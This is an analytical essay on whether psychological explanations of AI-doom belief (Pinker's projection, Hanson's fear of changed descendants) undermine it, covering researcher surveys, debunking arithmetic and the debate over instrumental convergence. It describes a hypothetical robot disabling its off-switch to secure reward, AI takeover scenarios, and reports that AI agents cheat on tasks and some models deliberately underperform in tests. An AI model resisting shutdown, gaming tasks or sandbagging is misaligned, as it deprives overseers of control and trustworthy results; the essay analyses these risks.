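# Psychological and religious explanations of belief in AI doom

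## What believers in AI doom claim, and when the causes of a belief count against it

Belief in AI doom is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. People who discuss it often estimate that chance, which they call p(doom), and their estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

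Many critics of belief in AI doom dispute the reasoning behind it, while others explain why people hold it. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks believers project a male drive for dominance onto machines. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they fear change in their descendants, and several writers have remarked that the belief closely resembles a religious apocalypse. Whether these explanations should reassure someone who worries about AI depends on what believers claim and on when the cause of a belief counts against it.

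### The argument and some people who hold it

Believers in AI doom argue that AI companies are building systems that may soon be more capable than people at most of what gives people power over the world, such as science, engineering and persuasion. Nobody yet has a reliable method for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, so a very capable system could end up with goals that differ from ours. Almost any goal would give the system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, even if it didn't hate anyone. Believers call this instrumental convergence. People who tried to stop the system would face something better at planning than they are, and they would lose control, probably for good.

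As of late 2026, some believers in AI doom work at the companies that build AI systems or help govern them. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On November 9, 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By a takeover he meant that AI systems are in charge on Earth, and a person who wants to stop them has about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He said the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, on a podcast, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts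 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger said Coxon was right about the danger. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Hubinger considers today's models low-risk but worries about later systems that improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning them.

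Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying, whereas Christiano's is for people losing control. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die after that, and he considers the loss of self-determination a terrible outcome even if nobody does. Both outcomes fall under AI doom belief as defined above, but someone could accept either figure and reject the other.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

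Do AI researchers in general agree? It depends a lot on what one asks them.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers who had published AI papers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the low figure leaves out a further group who worried about control or alignment. That group made up 4.0% of answers. Because an answer could fall into more than one category, the two groups together account for at most 7.4%. In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks.

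Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked them for probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods by the researcher who led it. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

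These surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can think there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI ends humanity and still answer "fake news" to a question about the biggest worry, since fake news is already here. The answers to the open question do show that extinction was not the first worry that came to mind for most researchers in 2024.

Each team criticizes the other's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as oracles and hides how unsure they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the probability survey because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." AI Impacts points out that about 15% of the people it contacted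 responded, against about 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, and that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," which gave worried people little more reason than others to take part.

In one of the survey's checks, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. So the overall figure does not come from a group of worried researchers who were especially keen to answer the survey. It may not come from much reflection either, since 5% is a natural answer to give about a frightening possibility one has hardly considered. A critic who explains why Christiano says "coin flip" has therefore not explained why the median researcher says 5%, and may need a different explanation for each.

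Newer results are consistent with this mixture. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each pick, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, though people can want a slower pace for many reasons besides extinction.

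### When a cause undermines a belief

Critics who explain why people believe in AI doom often treat the explanation as showing that the belief is unfounded. A critic can be right about why people believe it and still be wrong to conclude anything from that about whether it is true. Treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is false is the genetic fallacy. Suppose a man who is terrified of flying feels sure that his plane will crash. His terror explains his belief, but it is not evidence that the plane is safe.

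The man's terror still matters in another way. He would have felt just as sure about any plane, sound or faulty, so the other passengers can learn nothing about this one from his certainty. A critic who points this out is offering a debunking explanation, which is a better argument than the fallacy. It is an account of a belief's causes that is meant to show the belief does not depend on evidence for its truth. First, the causal account must be true. The man's belief must have come from his fear and not, say, from seeing fluid leak from the wing. Second, there must be a reason to think that the cause would produce the belief whether or not the danger were real. This second requirement is easy to forget when the causal account is good, but many fears, such as the fear of snakes, have a psychological cause and still respond to danger.

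Some arithmetic shows how much a debunking explanation can achieve. Say you start out giving the AI danger a 5% chance of being real, and then learn that an expert believes in it. You think this expert would believe with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{expert believes}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 17\%.$$

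The expert's belief has more than tripled your estimate. Now a psychologist convinces you that temperament alone determines whether the expert holds this belief, and that the expert would hold it with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true. The same formula then gives 0.025 divided by 0.5, which is 5%. This is your original estimate, so the expert's belief no longer gives you any evidence.

A partly successful debunking gives an estimate in between. If temperament only makes the expert more easily alarmed, so that the chance of the expert believing in the danger is 0.8 if it is real and 0.6 if it is not, the estimate is about 6.6%. None of these explanations can bring the estimate below 5%, because that would require the expert to be *more* likely to believe in the danger when it is absent than when it is present, and being prone to fear or religion does not have that effect.

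A debunking explanation removes the reason to take a believer's word for a claim, but it does not disprove the claim or answer an argument that people can check for themselves. Christiano, for example, says that part of what changed his mind was hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. Anyone can look at those results and consider what they imply about how soon AI will surpass people, and Christiano's temperament has no bearing on the answer. But he also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). That is a judgment call, so a listener who cannot evaluate the approaches has to trust his judgment, and a good debunking explanation would weaken the reason to do so.

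A critic can also challenge the testimony without appealing to psychology. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public hears Hubinger's 10% as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Applied to the example, the objection is that nobody has justified the 0.8 and the 0.2. This seems a fair point, and it is easier to establish than a theory of why Hubinger believes what he does. It applies equally to an expert who puts the risk at 0.1%.

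The charge that doom talk is marketing concerns why people say that AI may kill everyone, rather than why they believe it. Coxon denied this charge when he resigned.

### Ignorance as a rival explanation, and the symmetry reply

Believers and skeptics may differ in what they know as well as in temperament. Field tested this idea by emailing a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% responded, giving a sample of 111, two thirds of them academics. Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts from AI safety and several from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." Each then read one of four short passages (three warnings about technology and a neutral news article) and rated the statements again.

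Many experts did not know the safety literature, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Those who knew the concepts worried more. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

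This explanation is more generous than most, because ignorance can be corrected and doesn't reflect badly on anyone's character, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of the correlation may come from a small group. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship program where Field did the study, and they both knew the concepts and rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. People who were already worried may also have read more about the subject. The passages should have reduced ignorance a little, yet they produced no significant change of opinion, although five minutes or so of reading is a weak intervention. The AI Impacts result is also difficult for Field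 to explain. If ignorance made people complacent, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject should have given a lower median than everyone else, but they gave the same one.

Field's explanation shows that believers can also explain their opponents' views by their causes. It gives a cause for skepticism, much as Pinker and Hanson give causes for fear, and it is open to the same questions. The symmetry reply generalizes this point by saying that believers can question skeptics' motives in any way that critics question believers' motives. People who build AI for a living stand to lose money and pride if it is unsafe. Many people dislike frightening thoughts or sounding like cranks. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI, as one would expect if interest shapes opinion. Skeptics can reply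 that a safety researcher's salary depends on there being something to fear, and that in Field's sample the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

The same arithmetic applies to disbelief. If an expert would disbelieve in the danger with probability 0.2 if it is real and 0.8 if it is not, learning of that disbelief lowers a 5% estimate to about 1.3%. If the expert's stake in the industry makes both probabilities 0.5, the estimate returns to 5%. One side's beliefs may still be better founded than the other's, and some stories about motives may be truer than others. But a critic who wants to discount only the believers has to show that their opinions respond less to the facts than the skeptics' do, and a plausible account of why someone might be afraid does not show that.

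## Steven Pinker's claim that AI dystopias project alpha-male psychology, from 2015

When the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, Steven Pinker (2015) answered in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." This is the best-known sentence from his explanation of AI fear, though people usually cite the explanation from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

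Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes some people's desire to dominate everyone around them to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. A machine that engineers design for a job has no such history. He concludes that anyone who expects a superhuman machine to depose its masters has mistaken a fact about primates, mostly the males, for a fact about intelligence. This is projection, which means attributing one's own or one's species' motives to something that lacks them.

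Pinker finds it "telling" that many techno-prophets never consider that AI might develop "along female lines," able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocents or rule civilization. This remark is about the people who fear AI, so it needs separate evidence, which he doesn't give. His argument about machines doesn't depend on it. One personality study found no link between "dark" traits such as narcissism and fear of AI, although one might expect domineering people to find a domineering machine easier to imagine.

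The essay also addresses the worry, which has little to do with dominance, that a machine might pursue one goal, such as commandeering energy, so cleverly that it tramples on other goals, such as human safety. Pinker answers this worry with a forecast, so even in 2015 his case did not rest on projection alone. He says engineers will build in safeguards with the same common sense that they apply to table saws and food processors, and will have plenty of time to do it because progress in AI is "hype-defyingly slow."

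### Later versions of the claim

Pinker's 2018 book keeps the reasoning but puts less emphasis on gender. *We're told to fear robots*, the Popular Science adaptation of the chapter, omits the phrase "alpha-male", and Pinker instead traces the fear to a "Nietzschean will to power". The adaptation also omits the book's joke that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. Pinker now says that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. That seems right as a statement of what is possible, but it doesn't explain how an engineer could build such a mind.

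Most of the chapter's new arguments are about AI's abilities rather than its motives. Pinker argues that intelligence is a collection of gadgets for particular problems, so it makes little sense to imagine one system with unlimited amounts of it. He rejects foom, the scenario in which one AI rapidly improves itself until it can overpower everyone else, partly because a machine that designs a faster chip still needs somebody to manufacture it. He calls the fear of misaligned goals "self-refuting" because it assumes that people would be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI could rewire brains but would misunderstand a simple request.

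In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator" that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our violent ancestors. If we had descended from elephants, we might have linked intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They argue that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection.

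The elephants are good evidence that an intelligent creature need not strive for rank. But the argument's last step does not follow. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, points out that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, other processes may produce one too.

### The coffee-fetching robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the main reply to Pinker in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He quotes the alpha-male sentence and answers that a machine will acquire aims such as self-preservation anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective its makers give it, "regardless of its gender." This is again the argument from instrumental convergence, which implies that a machine could harm people without wishing to dominate them, just as people harm frogs when they drain a marsh to build houses.

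Russell's favorite illustration is a robot that fetches coffee, which he used against LeCun and Zador in a Facebook argument preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death or wish for power.

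LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguard terms. The numbers bear him out too. Suppose the robot loses an amount $c$ whenever it interferes with the switch. Then it compares

$$\text{interfere: } 1 - c \qquad \text{with} \qquad \text{leave the switch alone: } 0.99,$$

and any penalty above 0.01 makes it leave the switch alone. LeCun also noted that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to stay on.

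For this fix to work, the penalty must exceed $pR$, where $p$ is the chance of a switch-off and $R$ is the reward. If people are 30% likely to stop the robot and the reward is 1, the penalty must be above 0.3, which is easy to arrange. It is harder to ensure that the robot actually receives the penalty. Suppose the penalty applies only when somebody notices the interference, which happens one time in ten. A penalty of 0.05 then lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.005, less than the 0.01 it gains by disabling the switch, so it goes back to disabling it. The same thing happens if the designers penalize tampering with the switch but forget to penalize talking the human out of using it.

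Russell has shown that a machine can have reason to resist people without any of the motives that Pinker says believers project. I think the fear of AI therefore does not depend on projection, even if some people got it that way. LeCun has shown that the bad result comes from an omission in the objective, and that a tiny correction fixes it in the toy case. Neither man's arithmetic can establish whether designers of a far more capable system would find all the omissions.

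They did argue about a real example, Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought it unremarkable that side effects had emerged and the company had corrected them. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who was trying to mediate, suggested that a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

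Zador made a better version of Pinker's argument that belief in AI doom is projection. He allowed that killing the human might be one way for a robot to avoid being switched off, but said people fix on it because killing is what people tend to do. A robot that is not all-powerful would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could simply put a force field around its switch. On this account, believers project human methods rather than human desires onto machines. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. That seems a good answer if the worry is loss of control, but a weaker one if the worry is extinction.

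The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had already proposed a different projection in a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He argued that Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence that pursues one goal at any cost because its own companies behave that way, so what it really fears is unrestrained capitalism. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in January 2018, in *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, that the worry is about computers and that much of it came from academics rather than capitalists. The history supports Alexander, since Russell's list of people who raised concerns includes the academics Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. But Chiang's comparison, if accurate, is also some evidence that the danger is real. Russell uses fossil fuel corporations as an example of powerful systems that pursue a fixed objective and do enormous damage,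 though nobody designed them to.

### What Pinker shares with the people he criticizes

Pinker separates goals from intelligence, but so does the argument he rejects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pinker infers that a brilliant machine need not want to conquer us, while Bostrom and Russell infer that it need not care about us either. They use instrumental convergence to explain why that indifference would be dangerous.

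Pinker's 2015 argument conflicts with the part of his 2018 chapter that calls misalignment self-refuting. The chapter says that intelligence consists of abilities like balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so engineers don't have to add them separately. He has a point about understanding, since a machine that responds to "grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head is not very intelligent. But understanding a request is different from wanting to fulfill it, as Pinker himself clearly explained in 2015.

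Instrumental convergence has weaknesses of its own. The coffee robot chooses its actions by calculating their expected reward. LeCun objected in 2019 that essentially no AI system worked like that, since engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their tasks without consulting any objective. Turner, who spent years trying to prove theorems about when seeking power is optimal, now holds a related view, that rewards shape a system's habits during training and do not specify a goal that it then pursues. He thinks both sides of the Facebook debate were confused, because they should have been arguing about how *probable* power-seeking is, given realistic uncertainty about a machine's goals.

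A June 2026 paper goes further and argues that no defense of instrumental convergence is strong enough for the doom argument. The coffee case illustrates the difficulty, since the robot has a reason to protect only one switch during one errand. The doom argument requires machines to have a reason to take power from everybody permanently, and that reason must outweigh the risks of trying and whatever else their training has made them care about. The claim that some power is useful for most goals is much weaker. A believer can reply that the probability doesn't need to be high, since even a few percent would be alarming, but that estimate also needs a defense.

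### Pinker and his critics, 2018 to 2026

Elon Musk was among the first to object. On a podcast in February 2018, Pinker said that if Musk took the AI threat seriously, he would stop building self-driving cars. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker* (Morris, 2018) reports Musk's reply that if even Pinker couldn't tell a car's narrow AI from general AI with "an open-ended utility function," then humanity was "in deep trouble." Pinker's remark was a poor argument, but their underlying disagreement was about general AI, which Pinker doubts is a coherent idea. He repeated this doubt five years later in an interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), predicting that we will probably always have devices that beat humans at some things and not at others.

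Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, published a long line-by-line critique of the *Enlightenment Now* chapter later in 2018 and a shorter attack in January 2019. Torres accused Pinker of quoting people out of context and ignoring the scholarly literature. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) agreed and called the chapter "jam-packed with bad scholarship." One dispute was over Russell, whom Pinker had listed among the experts who were not worried.

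Pinker replied in an email that he allowed a colleague to publish. He first wrote that Torres was trying to make a career of warning about AI, so a book dismissing the threat endangered that career. This is another debunking explanation, and it doesn't answer the complaints about quotation. But the email also contains Pinker's most direct answer to Russell. He accused people who spread fear of AI of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that we need safeguards. Nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paper clips, he wrote, for the same reason that his food processor has a safety guard. This is the same point as LeCun's penalty term, and it shows that Pinker's case does not rest on projection alone.

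By 2022 projection had become a minor part of Pinker's argument. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker mentioned the "alpha-male lust for domination" once, as one of several mistakes that follow from treating intelligence as a superpower. Aaronson answered the larger point, and neither of them discussed the coffee robot. Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but said that a simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster would surely count. Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to quantum physics or world government, and that faster thinking would not speed up experiments.

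Pinker offered a different psychological explanation in March 2023, in letters to the writer Richard Hanania prompted by Hanania's essay on diminishing returns to intelligence. In a passage reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people who worry about AI add one dubious assumption to another until they are far beyond experience, and he calls this an "occupational hazard" of a community that prides itself on brainpower. Hanania said it helped shape his thinking. This explanation fits people who worry about AI better than the alpha-male one does. Long chains of reasoning are a real weakness of theirs, and each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely. The remaining probability may still be too high to be reassuring, since five steps that are each 80% likely leave a 33% chance that all five hold.

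The argument became personal in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and complained that Pinker had spent years saying, or boosting others who said, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male." In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, said the accusation puzzled him, and distinguished attacks on ideas from attacks on people. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander's paraphrase is unfair to the 2015 essay, which includes an argument about goals. But Pinker also called it "telling" what techno-prophets fail to imagine, so it isn't very surprising that they take it personally.

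Pinker returned to the subject at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The essay opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander coauthored, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels and then kills humanity with biological weapons. The AI in this scenario, which Pinker finds far-fetched, kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment," not because it has an alpha male's desire to dominate. Yet when Pinker went on Michael Shermer's podcast four days later, the episode description began its list of questions with whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*).

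### The 2015 premises in 2026

The forecast in Pinker's 2015 essay has aged badly. He wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away," mocking forecasters who always give the same answer. That range, 2030 to 2040, now sounds plausible. He also thought that nobody would have a lasting economic reason to build such a machine, and in 2018 he added that he knew of no projects to build one, although DeepMind and OpenAI had both already named it as their aim.

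*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) compares Pinker's predictions about AI progress with what happened. In 2022 Pinker doubted that scaled-up language models would stop making the silly mistakes of earlier ones, such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker had hedged ("Perhaps, though I doubt it"), but the premise that AI progress is "hype-defyingly slow" is no longer tenable.

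Pinker's premise about safeguards has held up better. Developers released their systems step by step, and they train them to behave. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their twentieth-century highs, because modern societies learn from their accidents. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, as he was doing. I suspect both are right, but the accidents behind those statistics all left survivors who could study them.

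Engineers have learned from the feedback so far that training can produce habits they did not intend. AI agents sometimes cheat on the tasks people give them, and in tests some models have deliberately done worse than they could.

Pinker can fairly say that none of this looks like an alpha male. A model that cuts corners, or quietly does less than it could, is not trying to rule anyone. But nobody asked for this behavior, and Pinker argued that machines would have the goals their designers gave them. The models also seem to understand their instructions, so the problem isn't the stupid literalism he ridiculed in 2018. If such behavior goes unnoticed, LeCun's answer is weaker too, because the penalty that stopped working for the coffee robot also depended on somebody noticing. LeCun could reply that developers can correct these habits once they find them, as Facebook did with clicks.

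This behavior is weak evidence for takeover. A model can cheat on a task without any plan that extends beyond it, and doing poor work doesn't gain it resources. Neither habit shows what a model would do with a realistic chance to take control and keep it. Small deceptions would appear early on if AI systems were heading toward large ones, as a believer might say, but they would also appear if the systems simply remained unreliable at their work.

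## Robin Hanson's claim that AI fear is mostly fear of changed descendants, from 2023

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks that most people who fear AI are really afraid of the future. He argued this on his blog in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. In four decades among futurists and their audiences, he had noticed that people feel vaguely optimistic about the distant future until someone describes it in plausible detail. His book *The Age of Em*, about a world run by emulations of human brains, made them deeply uncomfortable. Most people dismiss such descriptions as science fiction. ChatGPT made that harder to do, and Hanson thinks this is why they began to support a pause in AI development.

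### The future without AI

Hanson argues that our descendants will have values alien to ours whether or not anyone builds AI. He assumes that human culture is very malleable, and that its rate of change over the last 100,000 years has roughly tracked that of technology and the economy. He also expects these rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If culture changed fifty times faster than it does now, a thousand years' worth of change would take 20 years. A woman who was forty when the acceleration began would, at sixty, share the world with powerful younger people who were, in Hanson's terms, unaligned, and whose values she might find appalling.

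The fiftyfold figure fits another of Hanson's forecasts, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. He thinks the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may double every few months after a transition. Fifteen years divided by fifty is 3.6 months. But he places that transition "sometime in the next few centuries," and if it takes three centuries, nobody alive today will meet these descendants.

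This future also probably could not arrive without AI. A thousand years of change would have to happen in the nearly twenty years it takes a child to grow up. Brain emulations running at high speed could change that fast, but they are machines too, and many people would find them about as strange as AI. If ordinary humans changed at only five times the present rate, the same change would take two hundred years, and the generations in conflict would never overlap.

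Hanson compares this future with foom and acknowledges three differences. Foom makes descendants out of metal and math instead of sex and parenting, which he doubts can matter so much. It happens much faster, which he finds implausible. It is also less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans, because one AI takes over rather than a whole world changing. This last difference affects whether the older generation retires on its investments or dies. Hanson admits that a peaceful retirement is "far from assured" in the future without AI as well.

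Hanson's historical examples are nuclear energy and the genetic engineering of humans. Fifty years ago, he says, the public had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear future and in effect voted against it. He worries that people will do the same to AI, and then to the next big change, until progress stops. The examples show that public fear can hold back a technology, but they are weaker evidence about what people feared, since someone who opposes a nuclear plant may be worried about radiation rather than his descendants' values.

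In a note added to the post, Hanson reported that most people who responded worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans, because the humans would still share more of our values, but that they "really can't explain much about why." People often can't explain a sound judgment, so we can infer little from this about whether they were right. Hanson also needs some further cause to explain why AI seems worse to them, since anyone who simply feared change should fear both futures about equally.

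### Othering and mind children

He offered one that same month in a Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He wrote that people are "othering" AIs, as they have often singled out human groups for suspicion and exclusion. He blamed this partly on prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly on fear of change, which is stronger because we know so little about what future AIs will be like.

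Most of the essay is about what AIs would do. Some believers say that humans rarely rob and kill each other because we care about one another, and that AIs might not care. Hanson answers that economists attribute this restraint mostly to legal punishment and social disapproval. Working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their property, but anyone who joins the first such revolution has to worry about being the target of the second. He expects the same incentives to restrain AIs. He also expects companies to design AIs to fit into human social roles and to test them for deception.

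Retirees have an advantage that humans would lack, however, because workers expect to grow old themselves but AIs would not expect to become human. Hanson's point about later revolutions is stronger, because today's AIs might worry that newer models would treat them as they had treated humans.

Hanson puts the chance of foom at much less than one percent. He thinks it requires a sudden and very broad advance that one project keeps secret, and an AI whose values change radically without its owners noticing. This forecast gives a worried reader more reason to relax than anything he says about prejudice, and its soundness doesn't depend on whether people are prejudiced against robots.

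In his second essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published later in 2023, Hanson says evolution gave us a fear of strange and powerful rivals. He thinks this fear is a mistake when applied to future AIs, because they will be "literally our descendants." He defines a person's genes as whatever codes for their behavior and that of their descendants, and says most of that coding has been in culture for at least ten thousand years. By this definition, AIs will carry our genes if we give them our laughter, friendship, law and music, and they pass these on to the AIs they build.

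Hanson compares AIs to people who settle in space. Someone might want to forbid anyone from leaving Earth because space is bigger, so its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks this ban would be a mistake, because the settlers would be our descendants too, and evolution gives us no general reason to favor one kind of descendant over another before they exist. But a parent on Earth might still reasonably worry that the settlers would kill everyone there.

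The appeal to evolution has another problem, which one of Hanson's readers illustrated with adoption. If some members of a species adopted infants at random from the whole population, they would have more "descendants" in Hanson's sense, but natural selection wouldn't spread the habit, because the adopted infants would be no more likely than any others to carry genes for adopting. Hanson can reply that the adopters pass on their culture. That may be true, but then evolved instincts about DNA relatives are irrelevant, and it is hard to see why fearing AI would be an *evolutionary* mistake.

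Hanson claims that people fear AI because they fear change and strangers. He also argues that we should favor our descendants whatever they are made of. Either claim could be true without the other. The second has no bearing on p(doom), because someone who fully accepted it could still think AI had an even chance of wiping out humanity, though they would be less upset about what came afterward.

### Carlsmith's reply

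The most careful reply is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson argues that people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless future. Hanson, on this reading, thinks AIs are no more likely to do either, and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favoritism toward one's own group.

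The charge of prejudice depends on the middle step. If AIs are more likely to kill everyone, then fearing them more is no more a prejudice than fearing a neighbor who likes to murder people, an example Carlsmith gives. He adds that committed believers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, don't mind that AIs are made of silicon and are generally happy to care about AIs' welfare.

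Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for the middle step. Training an AI to fit into the human economy doesn't guarantee that its values resemble ours. Laws that protect humans may also fail once AIs have most of the hard power, because the incentives Hanson describes depend on the police being able to arrest whoever breaks the law.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on a point Carlsmith had left out. Smart people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. AIs may not form a side either, though many takeover stories assume they will. Another reader answered that unless many AIs are reliably aligned, the result could be much the same for us. Both points seem right. Division among AIs makes a planned takeover less likely, but it doesn't make people safe, since people have often lost out in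 wars between powers that had no particular quarrel with them.

Carlsmith has more sympathy for the other half of Hanson's case, that future humans will differ from us more than believers assume. He is uncomfortable with the idea of controlling future people's values, and says that those who work on alignment should feel the same discomfort about AIs. But if drift in human values would lead to a world we would judge worthless even after careful thought, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over human values too.

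Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't stop their descendants' values from changing. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature would be glad that the process that made it didn't make something else, even a creature devoted to maximizing suffering. He would rather ask whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, abolition was an improvement by his own standards. Hanson can't easily say this, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He therefore ends up recommending that we imitate the Greeks' restraint even though, on his account, they would be horrified by the result.

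### Believers who like change

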